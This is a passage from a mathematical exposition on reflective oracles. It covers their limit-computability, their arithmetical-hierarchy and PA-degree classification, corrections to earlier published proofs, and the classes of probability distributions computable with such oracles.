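The program's guess for a query is the value in its current table, or 1/2 if that table doesn't cover the query yet. Once the search has settled at stage m, every later table it tries agrees with the table at stage m to within 2⁻ᵐ on the first m queries. The guesses therefore converge, although the program cannot detect when the search has settled.

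### Why the limit is a reflective oracle

Let O₁, O₂, O₃, ... be the tables on which the search settles. From stage k onwards, the value of a query changes by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, then 2⁻ᵏ⁻², and so on. These changes add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the tables converge to a limit O, and Oₖ is within 2⁻ᵏ of it. The output probabilities from k-step runs with Oₖ therefore never exceed those with O.

These estimates also never decrease as k grows. Suppose a query has the value v at stage k and v′ at stage k + 1. Then v′ ≥ v − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, so

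v′ − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ ≥ v − 2⁻ᵏ.

The left side is the probability of the reply 1 at stage k + 1, and the right side is its probability at stage k. The same holds for the reply 0. Runs at stage k + 1 can also take one more step and make one more query, so no output becomes less likely.

It remains to show that P₁⁽ᵏ⁾(T, x) rises all the way to P₁(T, x). For any δ > 0, there is an N such that T, with oracle O, outputs 1 within N steps with probability at least P₁(T, x) − δ. There are only finitely many runs of this length, and they use finitely many queries. Once k is at least N and the table covers all of these queries, each of these runs is possible at stage k, though an oracle call may end it. The probability that a call does so goes to 0 as k grows, and the table's values approach those of O. So the limit of P₁⁽ᵏ⁾(T, x) is at least P₁(T, x) − δ for every δ > 0, and therefore equals P₁(T, x).

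If P₁(T, x) > p for a query (T, x, p), then P₁⁽ᵏ⁾(T, x) > p from some stage on. All later tables are partially reflective, so they give the query the value 1, and therefore O(T, x, p) = 1. Similarly, if P₀(T, x) > 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0. These are the two conditions for a reflective oracle, so O is reflective, and the program limit-computes it.

### The size of the subtraction

In the 2016 paper, Leike and colleagues subtract only 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ from the probability of each reply. This is enough when the table comes from rounding a reflective oracle, because each value is then within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ of the true one. But it isn't enough for their lemma, which says that the estimates never decrease. For example, if a query's value goes from 1/2 at stage 1 to 1/4 at stage 2, the probability of the reply 1 falls from 1/4 to 1/8. Their proof uses the inequality above, which is true whatever is subtracted. But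 its two sides are the reply probabilities at stages k + 1 and k only if 2⁻ᵏ is subtracted at stage k, as Wyeth and colleagues do.

The smaller subtraction can also be less than the distance from a table to the limit. Both papers state that the table at stage k is within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ of the limit, but the distance can be 2⁻ᵏ. For example, the values 0, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, ... obey the extension rule and converge to 1/2, which is 2⁻¹ away from the value at stage 1. Subtracting 2⁻ᵏ covers this case as well.

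The 2016 theorem still holds with the smaller subtraction, because the last step of its proof requires only that the output probabilities converge, and they do, even if they sometimes decrease. A k-step run makes at most k oracle calls. At each call, the reply differs from the limit oracle's with probability less than 2 × 2⁻ᵏ, including the chance that the run ends, so the total effect on the output is below 2k/2ᵏ. At k = 20, this is less than 0.00004.

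### Where the proof uses the existence theorem

Leike and colleagues call their proof of existence constructive. The search is an explicit procedure, and the program can run it without a reflective oracle. But the proof that the search never runs out of tables starts with a reflective oracle from the earlier fixed-point theorem and rounds it.

The infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem isn't necessary here, although no published source seems to point this out. It is enough to find, for every finite K, a chain of length K made of partially reflective tables. If the search ran out of tables, it would have tried every chain, so there would be a longest one, which is impossible if chains of every finite length exist.

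To find a chain of length K, we can use the games of Fallenstein and colleagues. We take the first K queries and cut off each machine after K steps, or earlier if it makes a query outside the first K. A machine that is cut off outputs 0. All the machines now halt with a bit, query the oracle only about one another and make at most K calls, so the game method applies. The game has K(2K + 1) players, and by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, which gives a correct answer to each of the K queries about the shortened machines.

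We then round these answers to the grids for k = 1, 2, ..., K, keeping the first k queries for each k. The k-step runs never overestimate the output probabilities of the shortened machines, for the same reason as before. The rounded tables are therefore partially reflective, and each extends the last. This gives a chain of length K without assuming that a reflective oracle exists. The search then produces one in the limit, which gives a new proof that reflective oracles exist and does not need the axiom of choice.

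We can also restrict the search to find reflective oracles with particular properties. For the earlier machine that asks the oracle about itself and outputs the reply unchanged, the oracle may answer 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. If we require every table to give this query the value 1, an infinite chain still exists, because some reflective oracle gives the query that value and we can round it. The restricted search therefore converges to a reflective oracle that gives this query the value 1. The same works for 0 and 1/2, so there are at least three limit-computable reflective oracles.

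### Step reflective oracles and larger alphabets

The search described so far may not produce a step reflective oracle. If a machine loops forever, its k-step runs never output anything, so the test never restricts the oracle's answers about that machine. Wyeth and colleagues restrict these answers by adding conditions to the definition of "partially reflective".

They allow any finite set of output symbols and give each symbol α its own table. A query (T, x, p) in this table asks whether T outputs α on input x with probability above p. The two original conditions become:

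1. if the k-step runs output α with probability above p, the value is 1;
2. if they output symbols other than α with total probability above 1 − p, the value is 0.

For each machine, input and symbol, Wyeth and colleagues then require the values in the table not to increase as p increases, and allow at most one threshold to have a value other than 0 or 1.

The remaining conditions connect the symbols. For each machine and input, each symbol has a lowest threshold at which its value is 0, taken to be 1 if there is none. These thresholds must add up to at least 1. Each symbol also has a highest threshold at which its value is 1, taken to be 0 if there is none, and these must add up to at most 1. The second condition rules out the earlier case of three symbols that all switch at 0.9, once the table includes a threshold between 1/3 and 0.9.

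A program can check all of these conditions in finite time. Rounding a step reflective oracle produces tables that satisfy them. For each symbol, the oracle's value is 1 at every threshold below a switching point and 0 at every threshold above it. The lowest threshold with value 0 is therefore at or above the switching point, and the highest with value 1 is at or below it. Since the switching points add up to 1, the lowest thresholds with value 0 add up to at least 1, and the highest with value 1 add up to at most 1.

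To show that the limit has the step property, Wyeth and colleagues use the fact that a value strictly between 0 and 1 stays so at every later stage. At stage k, such a value is at least 2⁻ᵏ from both 0 and 1, and its changes up to any later stage add up to less than 2⁻ᵏ. So for each machine, input and symbol, at most one threshold ever takes an intermediate value. Every other threshold enters the table with the value 0 or 1 and keeps it.

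Every rational threshold eventually enters the table. For each output symbol, the thresholds with the value 1 all lie below those with the value 0, and no gap can separate the two groups because it would contain infinitely many rational numbers. The answers therefore switch at a single point. As the table grows, the highest threshold with the value 1 and the lowest with the value 0 both converge to this point. Summed over the symbols, the highest thresholds with the value 1 always come to at most 1 and the lowest with the value 0 to at least 1, so the switching points sum to exactly 1. This proves that a limit-computable step reflective oracle exists for any finite set of output symbols.

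The proof again relies on an existence theorem, this time for step reflective oracles with many symbols. The 2015 fixed-point proof already gives the step property for two symbols, because it uses a separate number for each machine as its switching point. Wyeth and colleagues adapt that proof to more symbols by replacing the number with a probability distribution over the symbols, so that the switching points always sum to 1.

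They also fill in a technical step. The fixed-point theorem requires a form of continuity, which the 2015 proof checks by taking limits of sequences. That method is not valid in every infinite-dimensional space, but it is valid here because there are only countably many queries and machines. Wyeth had raised the problem in a comment on Fallenstein's January 2015 post.

The existence proof also works if different machines choose from different sets of symbols, as when players have different moves. The switching points must then sum to 1 within each set.

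Later work depends on this stronger theorem. Kusum, whose definition includes the step property, cites earlier papers for the claim that an oracle with this property can be limit-computable. The 2016 theorem alone would not support this claim, because its search can converge to an oracle without the step property.

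## Where reflective oracles sit in the arithmetical hierarchy

The search finds one limit-computable reflective oracle, but there are uncountably many reflective oracles. Some cannot solve the halting problem even if we can read their answer probabilities to any precision, and others lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. The set of all reflective oracles is still simple to define, because a program can detect any violation of the definition in finite time.

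### The set of all reflective oracles

Given value access to an oracle O, a program can eventually detect if O isn't reflective, but it can never confirm that O is reflective. O violates condition 1 if some query (T, x, p) has P₁(T, x) > p and O(T, x, p) < 1. To confirm the first inequality, the program runs T for more and more steps, using slight underestimates of the oracle's reply probabilities, until the runs that output 1 have a total probability above p. To confirm the second, it reads O(T, x, p) more and more precisely until the value is clearly below 1. It tests condition 2 similarly, and checks all queries in parallel so that it doesn't get stuck on one that has no violation.

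The set of reflective oracles is therefore effectively closed, or Π⁰₁. *Degrees of Unsolvability* (Simpson 2009) extends the arithmetical hierarchy from sets of numbers to sets of functions by letting the computable test use values of the function. Here the function is a name of the oracle, and the definition of "reflective" has the form "for all n, the test succeeds". The 2014 definition, with its rule about machines that never halt, did not have this form.

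The standard theorems about effectively closed sets apply to infinite sequences of bits, but an oracle is a list of real numbers. We can translate between them using the search from the previous section. An infinite chain of partially reflective tables, each extending the last, converges to a reflective oracle. The chain is also a name of that oracle, because its kth table is within 2⁻ᵏ of the limit. Conversely, we can turn any name of a reflective oracle into a chain. At stage k, we read the first k values to within 2⁻ᵏ⁻³ and round them to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The reading error is small enough that the rounded tables still pass the test and extend one another, as they would if we rounded the exact values.

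The finite chains form a tree in which each chain branches into its possible extensions, and the number of branches at each level has a computable bound. Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare (2010), in *Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination*, note that such a tree can be recoded as a binary tree without changing the Turing degree of any infinite path, so the standard theorems apply to reflective oracles.

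They apply to step reflective oracles too. An oracle that satisfies the two basic conditions lacks the step property exactly when some machine T and input x have thresholds p < p′ with O(T, x, p) < 1 and O(T, x, p′) > 0, and a program can detect such a pair.

The level Π⁰₁ is also exact, because the set of chains is not Σ⁰₁. Simpson proves that every nonempty Σ⁰₁ set of functions has a computable member. A program that confirms membership in such a set does so after reading finitely many values, so every function that starts with those values is a member, including the computable one that is 0 from then on. The set of chains has no computable member, because no reflective oracle is computable.

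### How simple a reflective oracle can be

Functions that are approximable from below form a level between "computable to any set precision" and "limit-computable". No reflective oracle is at this level. There seems to be no published proof of this, but it follows from the earlier step that if a machine with sampling access to O can output 1 with probability exactly x and 0 otherwise, then x is one of O's answer probabilities.

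For any query Q, let b be the probability that O answers 1 to Q. A machine that asks O the query Q and outputs the opposite answer outputs 1 with probability 1 − b. So there is a query to which O answers 1 with probability 1 − b, and a program can construct that query from Q. If O were approximable from below, we could compute lower bounds converging to b and to 1 − b. The lower bounds on 1 − b give upper bounds converging to b, so we could compute b to any precision for every query. Since no reflective oracle is computable, none is approximable from below, and the same argument rules out approximation from above.

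So limit-computability is the best of these guarantees that a reflective oracle can have. A general theorem of Kreisel's, which Diamondstone and colleagues present in their treatment of compactness, also implies that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. By this theorem, every nonempty effectively closed class of bit sequences has a member that a program with a halting oracle can compute. The program follows the class's tree upwards, using the halting oracle at each branching to determine which branches continue forever. The halting oracle can determine this because any branch that doesn't continue forever ends at some finite level, which an ordinary program can detect.

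The low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972, is stronger. It states that every nonempty effectively closed class has a low member. A set A is low if the ordinary halting oracle can solve the halting problem relative to A, which is to decide which programs halt when they can consult A. This problem is always strictly harder than A itself.

The proof by Diamondstone and colleagues prunes the tree once for each program. Suppose we have an infinite tree left and have reached program e. Remove every node that already contains enough information to make program e halt within a number of steps equal to the node's length. There are two cases:

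- If the remaining tree is infinite, we keep it. Program e then runs forever on every infinite path that is left.
- If the remaining tree is finite, we go back to the tree we had before. Program e then halts on every infinite path in it.

Whether this tree is finite or infinite, we learn whether program e halts relative to the path we are constructing, while deciding very little about the path. The halting oracle can determine which case applies, because an ordinary program would eventually detect that a tree is finite. By compactness, at least one infinite path survives every round of pruning. The halting oracle can solve the halting problem relative to that path, so the path is low.

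The theorem, applied to the tree of chains, gives a reflective oracle with a low name. Lowness is stronger than limit-computability, because the halting set is limit-computable but no low set can solve the halting problem. If one could, the halting problem relative to it would be at least as hard as the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle, which no halting oracle can solve.

A low name also makes more quantities limit-computable, such as the true output probability P₁(T, x) of a machine that may fail to halt. Given a name of the oracle, a program can confirm that P₁(T, x) > r in finite time whenever it is true, so this is a halting question relative to the name. If the name is low, a program with the ordinary halting oracle can decide the question for every rational r, and can therefore compute P₁(T, x) to any precision, in addition to the completion. If the reflective oracle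 is only known to be limit-computable, the same reasoning shows only that such a program can approximate P₁(T, x) from below.

The same holds for the oracle's own answer probabilities. The halting oracle can decide whether O(T, x, p) > r, even when O(T, x, p) = r. A reflective oracle with a low name therefore meets the strict definition of limit-computability in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper. Some functions with convergent guesses do not meet that definition.

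The number of wrong guesses can also be bounded. Diamondstone and colleagues show that every nonempty effectively closed class has a member for which a program can guess, for each e, whether program e halts relative to that member, changing its guess at most 2ᵉ⁺¹ times. So some reflective oracle has a name with this property. The bound does not limit when the last change happens.

### As hard as consistent guessing

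Every name of a reflective oracle solves consistent guessing, since we can round the answer probabilities for queries about ordinary programs. Conversely, consistent guesses are enough to compute some reflective oracle. This follows from the theorem that every PA degree computes a member of every nonempty effectively closed class, but the construction is simple enough to give directly.

We build a chain of tables one stage at a time. If the chain so far can be continued forever, then so can at least one of the finitely many candidates for the next table. For any two candidates A and B, we write a program that searches in parallel for a level at which A has no continuations left and a level at which B has none. The program outputs 1 if A fails first and 0 if B fails first. We then take a consistent guess about this program, and discard A if the guess is 1 and B if it is 0.

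As in the earlier construction of a complete extension of Peano arithmetic, the guess is arbitrary only when both choices are safe, so at least one good candidate always remains. We repeat this until only one candidate is left, add it to the chain, and move on to the next stage.

In his notes, Simpson follows Medvedev in treating a problem as the set of its solutions. One problem is strongly reducible to another if a single program turns every solution of the second into a solution of the first. It is weakly reducible if each solution of the second computes some solution of the first, possibly with a different program each time. The constructions above use one program in each direction, so finding a reflective oracle and consistent guessing are strongly reducible to each other.

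No individual reflective oracle has a Turing degree, because none has a simplest name. But the problem of finding a name of some reflective oracle does have a well-defined difficulty. It is exactly as hard as finding a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic.

### Reflective oracles outside the hierarchy

An effectively closed set can have very complicated members. For example, the set of all infinite bit sequences is effectively closed because it has no non-members to detect, and it contains every sequence, however complicated. Reflective oracles are more constrained, but Wyeth and colleagues show in an appendix that one can still be chosen to encode any information.

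Let L be a machine that loops forever on every input. The definition doesn't constrain the oracle's answers about L. Let S be any set of whole numbers, and require the oracle to answer 1 to all queries about L on input n if n is in S, and 0 if it isn't. Wyeth and colleagues construct a reflective oracle with these answers by holding them fixed while running the fixed-point argument. We can't just write the answers into an existing reflective oracle, because other machines may query the oracle about L, and their output probabilities would change. The same construction works for any group of machines that query the oracle only about one another, provided that the prescribed answers are reflective within the group.

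A machine with access to this oracle can decide whether n is in S with the single query (L, n, 1/2), and the answer is never random. By Tarski's theorem, the set of true sentences of arithmetic is not at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so if S is that set, the oracle isn't in the hierarchy either. Since there are uncountably many choices of S and only countably many definitions in the hierarchy, most reflective oracles are outside it.

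Wyeth and colleagues state that every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, though no single reflective oracle works for all of them. They conclude that not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. Kusum accordingly writes only that a reflective oracle "can be chosen" to be limit-computable.

An oracle that stores S is always harder to compute than S. Suppose a machine with sampling access to O can decide S, giving the right bit with probability above 1/2 on each input. Then no program with access to S can compute O's answer probabilities to within 1/3. If one could, a machine could use O to decide S with certainty, use S to estimate O's answer probability for a query about the machine itself, and then contradict the prediction, as in the proof that no program can compute a reflective oracle.

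However, the oracle does not have to be much harder to compute than S. The chains that store S in the answers about L form an effectively closed class relative to S, so by Kreisel's theorem relative to S, one of them can be computed from the halting problem relative to S. For example, if S is the ordinary halting set, the resulting reflective oracle can be computed from the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle, but not from the halting set itself, so it is Δ⁰₃ but not Δ⁰₂. Repeating this with successively harder halting problems gives reflective oracles at every level from Δ⁰₂ upwards. This combination of results also seems to be unpublished.

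A reflective oracle can also fail to be limit-computable without being powerful enough to compute the halting set. By another theorem of Jockusch and Soare, which Diamondstone and colleagues prove, every nonempty effectively closed class has a member f such that every function computable from f is bounded by some computable function. For instance, if a program that consults f halts on every input, its running time has a computable bound. The halting oracle does not have this property, and neither does any uncomputable set computable from it.

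Let O be a reflective oracle with such a name f. Since f cannot compute the halting oracle, O cannot be used to solve the halting problem. O isn't limit-computable either. By Miller's theorem, some set of PA degree is computable from every name of O. This set is uncomputable, and it inherits the property from f. If O were limit-computable, the halting oracle could compute a name of O and therefore this set, which is impossible for an uncomputable set with that property.

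### Can a reflective oracle solve the halting problem?

Leike and colleagues derived a corollary from their 2016 theorem, stating that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. In the terms used here, it states that no machine T has both of these properties for every program e and every reflective oracle:

- if e halts, P₁(T, e) > 1/2;
- if e does not halt, P₁(T, e) < 1/2.

This is false as printed. Suppose T runs program e and outputs 1 if e halts. Then P₁(T, e) is 1 if e halts and 0 if it doesn't, so T has both properties without using the oracle.

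The definition requires the oracle to answer 0 to the query (T, e, 1/2) only if T *outputs 0* with probability above 1/2. The T in the counterexample outputs nothing when e does not halt, so the oracle can answer 1. In their proof, Leike and colleagues mistakenly infer that the oracle must answer 0 in this case because T outputs 1 with probability below 1/2.

To repair the corollary, we change the second property to P₀(T, e) > 1/2. T must now produce the correct bit more often than not, whether or not e halts. With this change, we can prove the stronger statement that, for every limit-computable reflective oracle O, no machine with access to O has both properties.

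The proof is otherwise the one that Leike and colleagues gave. Suppose T has both properties with O. Then the query (T, e, 1/2) returns 1 with certainty if e halts and 0 with certainty if it doesn't, so any machine with access to O can use O as a halting oracle. By the limit lemma, a program with a halting oracle can compute the values of O to any precision. So a machine with access to O can compute O's answer about that machine and do the opposite, which gives the same contradiction as before.

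The statement about each oracle needs the assumption that O is limit-computable, because storing the halting set in the answers about L gives a reflective oracle that solves the halting problem in one query. The original claim doesn't need this assumption because it is about a machine that works with every reflective oracle, and such a machine would have to work with the limit-computable ones too.

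Leike and colleagues explain the corollary by saying that the oracle's randomness removes the information needed to decide halting. The oracle that stores the halting set is a counterexample, because it solves the halting problem even though, like every reflective oracle, it must answer the liar machine's query with a fair coin flip. A limit-computable reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem because its values can be computed from a halting oracle. If it could, a machine could use it to compute the oracle's prediction of the machine's own output and then contradict that prediction.

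### The tables of the search do solve it

The repaired corollary is about sampling access. Value access can provide more. For the oracle that the search finds, the chain of tables O₁, O₂, O₃, … on which the search settles is a name that solves the halting problem.

Arslanov's completeness criterion implies this. *The noneffectivity of Arslanov's completeness criterion* states that a Σ⁰₁ set can solve the halting problem if and only if it can compute a fixed-point-free function, which takes the number of a program and returns the number of another program that lists a different set. Every PA degree computes such a function. By a result of Jockusch and colleagues, cited in *Generalizations of the Recursion Theorem* (2018), it is enough to compute a function whose value at each e differs from the output of program e on input e, if there is one. We can get this function from consistent guesses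 by guessing each output and taking the opposite bit.

The final chain has PA degree because it is a name of a reflective oracle. The search tries chains in a fixed order and never returns to one it has abandoned, so the final chain is the first infinite one in that order. A program can list the finite chains that come before it, because each one eventually turns out to have no infinite extension. The set of these finite chains and the final chain can be computed from each other, so the final chain has the same degree as a Σ⁰₁ set. By Arslanov's theorem, every Σ⁰₁ set of PA degree computes the halting problem, so the final chain does too. This application to reflective oracles does not seem to be in the literature.

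We can also check this directly. For each program e, we build a program Mₑ that runs e until it halts. If e halts after s steps, Mₑ runs the search for s steps, looks up the search's current guess for the query (Mₑ, ε, 1/2), and outputs 0 if the guess is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

Let this query be number j in the list, and let m be the larger of j and 3. Once the search has settled on its first m tables, its later guesses for query j and the limit oracle's answer are all within 1/8 of the value in Oₘ, so each of these guesses is within 1/4 of the limit oracle's answer. Suppose e halts after this point. If Mₑ outputs 1, the limit oracle must answer 1, so the guess is at least 3/4, but Mₑ outputs 1 only if the guess is at most 1/2. If Mₑ outputs 0, the limit oracle must answer 0, so the guess is at most 1/4, but Mₑ outputs 0 only if the guess is above 1/2. Both cases are impossible, so if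 e halts, it does so before the search has settled on its first m tables.

The final chain lets us find out when that happens. We run the search until its first m tables match O₁, …, Oₘ. They never change after that, because the search abandons a chain only after exhausting everything it leads to. If this takes t steps, we then run program e for t steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will.

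This does not contradict the repaired corollary, because the chain contains information that the oracle's answer probabilities do not. The same probabilities have many names, and not all of them can be used to solve the halting problem. If all of them could, every name would compute the final chain, since a program with a halting oracle can compute it. The final chain would then be a simplest name, which no reflective oracle has. The extra information is in how the search approaches each probability. For example, if the limit is 1/3, two values on each grid may be acceptable, and the search's choice between them depends on which alternatives it has already ruled out. A machine that samples the oracle can estimate the probability but cannot recover these choices.

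The low basis theorem and depth-first search both give names that can be computed from a halting oracle. A low name cannot be used to solve the halting problem, whereas the final chain from depth-first search is exactly as powerful as a halting oracle.

### A probability distribution that describes itself

A similar result exists for probabilities of logical sentences. In *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat (2015) start with a theory that can express facts about arithmetic and look for a coherent distribution P that gives every sentence a probability. Coherence requires, among other rules, that theorems get probability 1 and that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. P must also satisfy a reflection principle due to Christiano. If P(φ) lies strictly between two rationals a and b, then P must give probability 1 to the sentence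 "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

Christiano and colleagues had already shown that such distributions exist if P is a new symbol that the theory has no other axioms about. Christiano then asked whether a formula in the theory's own language could define P and satisfy the principle for that formula. This is difficult because the theory may prove facts about the formula that conflict with the probabilities P would have to assign.

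Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat prevent this with a formula that describes a procedure in two steps:

1. Search for a proof in the theory that P does *not* behave in some specified way on finitely many sentences. If there is one, behave in exactly that way.
2. Otherwise, use a halting oracle to list a complete consistent extension of a theory that describes a coherent distribution with the reflection property. Then read off the probabilities from the sentences in the list.

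If the theory could prove that some finite pattern of behaviour doesn't occur, it could also prove that the first step finds such a proof and produces a pattern that the theory rules out, which would make the theory inconsistent. So a consistent theory can't rule out any finite pattern. Kakutani's theorem then implies that a suitable distribution exists, and the second step finds one. A program with a halting oracle can carry out the whole procedure, so the distribution is limit-computable.

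The construction resembles the one for reflective oracles. In both cases, a fixed-point theorem shows that a solution exists, and a halting oracle then finds one by avoiding choices that lead to contradictions. The reflection principle also does not apply when a probability exactly equals a or b, just as a reflective oracle may answer either way at the exact threshold. With this construction, the theory can prove almost nothing specific about the distribution, which Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat regard as a weakness for agents that need to reason about their own beliefs.

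They also show that the distribution can't be computable. If it were, we could compute the probability of each sentence precisely enough to exclude either 0 or 1. This would give a program that separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible for a theory of this kind. They leave open whether such a distribution could be approximable from below, adding that this may be easy to refute. The same idea as for reflective oracles does refute it easily. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), approximating P(¬φ) from below also approximates P(φ) from above, and having approximations from both sides would make the distribution computable.

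## Which probability distributions become computable with a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle O answers questions about single bits, but together with a machine T it can define a probability distribution over infinite bit sequences. T receives the bits so far, called the history, and outputs the next one. If T may fail to halt, the oracle's completion still gives the next bit a probability. Let q(x) be the completed probability of a 1 after history x. The probability that the sequence starts with 101 is then q(ε) × (1 − q(1)) × q(10), where ε is the empty history.

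For a fixed step reflective oracle O, let C(O) be the set of distributions that machines define in this way. Leike and colleagues introduced this class in 2016 for an agent's environments, where the outputs also depend on the agent's actions. Kusum uses the version for bit sequences.

A machine with access to O can use binary search to compute the next-bit probabilities of any distribution in C(O) to any desired precision. Conversely, if a machine with access to O can compute a distribution's next-bit probabilities, the distribution is in C(O). As before, the machine can output 1 with exactly the right probability by comparing that probability with a random number. It halts with probability 1, so completion does not change its output distribution.

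### A class that a program can list

A program can list all machines T₁, T₂, T₃, …, and every machine defines a member of C(O), so this is also a list of C(O). No such list exists for the computable distributions, those for which a program can compute the probability of every finite string to any desired precision.

To see why, suppose a program lists programs for all computable distributions ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, …. We build a sequence one bit at a time. At step n, we choose a bit such that νₙ gives the string up to and including that bit a probability below 2/3. One of the two bits always gives a probability of at most 1/2, so we can find a suitable bit by approximating νₙ closely enough. The resulting sequence is computable, and so is the distribution that gives it probability 1. But this distribution differs from every νₙ, so it isn't on the list.

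The same construction, applied to C(O), gives a distribution that is still in C(O). Let D be the machine that, on a history of n − 1 bits, asks the oracle whether Tₙ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 on that history, and outputs the opposite of the answer. D is on the list, say as Tₘ. On a history of m − 1 bits it therefore behaves like the liar machine and outputs each bit with probability 1/2, so its distribution doesn't give probability 1 to any single sequence. Wyeth and colleagues use the same machine to show that some random strategies in their class have no deterministic counterpart in that class.

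### A mixture that dominates every member

A distribution ξ dominates a distribution ν if there is a constant c > 0 such that ξ(x) ≥ c × ν(x) for every finite string x. The probability of the data under ν is then at most 1/c times its probability under ξ, however much data arrives.

We can use a list of the class to construct a member that dominates all the others. Let μᵢ be the distribution that Tᵢ defines, and let ξ be the mixture that gives μᵢ the weight 2⁻ⁱ. The first n terms determine ξ(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ, so a machine with access to O can compute it to any precision. Since the fair-coin distribution is one of the μᵢ, ξ(x) is never 0, and the machine can also compute the next-bit probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x). So ξ is in C(O).

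The weights in Solomonoff induction, the classical theory of universal prediction, make this harder. They depend on the length of the shortest program for each hypothesis, so a program can only approximate them from below, and they may add up to less than 1. The next-bit probabilities may then not be approximable from below, as with Solomonoff's prior.

Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a machine Q that refers to its own completion. Let wᵢ be the weights and ξ the completed distribution of Q. On history x, Q outputs the bit a with probability

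(w₁μ₁(xa) + w₂μ₂(xa) + …) / ξ(x).

Q finds the denominator by querying the oracle about its own behaviour on shorter histories, rather than by running itself. Completion never lowers the probability of a bit, so multiplying by ξ(x) gives ξ(xa) ≥ w₁μ₁(xa) + w₂μ₂(xa) + …, and ξ dominates every μᵢ. The same inequality for x ensures that Q's output probabilities add up to at most 1.

### Why a deterministic oracle does not close the gap

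Ordinary Solomonoff induction deals with the listing problem by enlarging the class to include every semimeasure that can be approximated from below. A semimeasure is like a distribution, except that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x. A program can list these semimeasures, and one of them dominates the rest, but the next-bit probabilities of this dominant semimeasure are only limit-computable.

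Kusum points out that the same gap exists relative to any deterministic oracle A. The dominating semimeasure for A has next-bit probabilities that are limit-computable with A but not computable with A. An oracle for the halting problem relative to A can compute them. But this stronger oracle cannot compute a predictor that dominates everything it can approximate from below.

This follows from a diagonal argument. Suppose the forecasts of a predictor ξ are computable with A. Then A can also be used to compute a sequence in which ξ gives each bit a probability below 2/3, given the earlier bits. The first n bits together therefore have a probability below (2/3)ⁿ under ξ. The distribution that gives this sequence probability 1 is computable with A, so ξ does not dominate every distribution computable with A.

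With a reflective oracle, randomness prevents this. Let ξ be a dominating member of C(O), defined by a machine R. Let V be the machine that asks the oracle whether R outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 on the current history, and outputs the opposite of the answer. V's distribution is in C(O), so ξ dominates it with some constant c.

We can follow V's more likely output at each step and track the ratio of the probability ξ gives the string to the probability V gives it. This ratio starts at 1. If ξ's forecast is not exactly 1/2, V always outputs the bit with the lower probability under ξ, so the ratio falls by more than half. If the forecast is exactly 1/2, the ratio cannot rise, because V gives its more likely output a probability of at least 1/2. But the ratio never falls below c, so ξ's forecast can differ from 1/2 at most log₂(1/c) times along this path. From some point on, ξ forecasts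 exactly 1/2 at every step, and the oracle can answer V at random.

This consequence of domination does not seem to be in the literature, but Wyeth and colleagues make a related point about matching pennies, a game in which rational players randomise only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. They note that the oracle can influence a player's mixture enough to make the two values equal.

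### Between the computable and the limit-computable

Wyeth and colleagues show that C(O) strictly contains the computable distributions for every reflective oracle O, and that every distribution in C(O) is limit-computable if O is.

For the first inclusion, let ν be a computable distribution. On history x, a machine computes ν(x) with increasing precision until the bounds establish that ν(x) > 0. It then computes ν(x1)/ν(x) and outputs 1 with that probability. If ν(x) = 0, the machine never halts, and the oracle completes its output distribution arbitrarily. This doesn't affect the distribution over sequences, because some bit of x already had probability 0.

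To show that the inclusion is strict, Wyeth and colleagues refer to a diagonal argument in the 2016 paper. Consistent guessing also provides a direct example. If all ordinary programs are numbered M₁, M₂, M₃, …, a machine with the oracle can output the oracle's answer to the query (Mₙ, ε, 1/2) as its nth bit. If the resulting distribution were computable, a program could round estimates of its bit probabilities to get a consistent guess for every Mₙ, but no program can do this.

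The second inclusion uses the limit lemma. If O is limit-computable, a program with a halting oracle can compute O's answer probabilities to any precision. It can find each completion by binary search, moving up if the answer probability at the midpoint appears to be above 1/2 and down otherwise. The comparison with 1/2 can be wrong only if the midpoint is the completion itself, and in that case either direction is correct. A program with a halting oracle can therefore compute every member of C(O), so every member is limit-computable.

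The second inclusion is also strict. A limit-computable distribution can give probability 1 to the sequence whose nth bit records whether the nth program halts. If this distribution were in C(O), a machine could find the bits in order by querying the oracle about each one, and every reply would be certain. The machine would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible with a limit-computable reflective oracle.

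### Sampled and approximable from below

The members of C(O) are completed distributions. Before completion, a machine that may not halt defines only a semimeasure. Wyeth and colleagues call a semimeasure "O-sampled" if some machine with access to O outputs each next bit with exactly the probability the semimeasure assigns to it.

Without an oracle, probabilistic machines can sample from exactly the semimeasures whose next-bit probabilities can be approximated from below. We have already seen how a program approximates a machine's output probabilities from below. Conversely, given rising approximations to the probabilities of 0 and 1, a machine can output each bit with the right probability. Whenever one of the approximations increases, the machine labels a new stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, as long as the increase, with the corresponding bit. It also flips coins to generate a random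 number in the interval, and outputs the label of the stretch that contains the number. If the number is in the part that never gets a label, the machine runs forever.

The second direction also works with an oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues are unsure whether the first does, because the probabilities of the oracle's answers are unknown.

However, a reflective oracle can supply the missing approximations, a point no published source seems to make. For a machine T, let T⁽ᵏ⁾ be the machine that runs T for k steps, then outputs 1 if T has done so and 0 otherwise. T⁽ᵏ⁾ always halts, so a binary search finds its probability of outputting 1. The lower end of the search interval never exceeds this probability, even if the oracle answers randomly at a midpoint. As k grows, these lower bounds converge to P₁(T, x). Every O-sampled semimeasure can therefore be approximated from below with O, as long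 as the approximations may differ between runs.

We can't always avoid this variation. Suppose some method gave the same rising approximations on every run, for every machine. We could apply it to one machine that outputs the oracle's reply to a query and another that outputs the opposite. Once the two approximations added up to more than 2/3, the first approximation would be within 1/3 of the oracle's answer probability and the same on every run. We have already seen that no sampling procedure can do this for every query.

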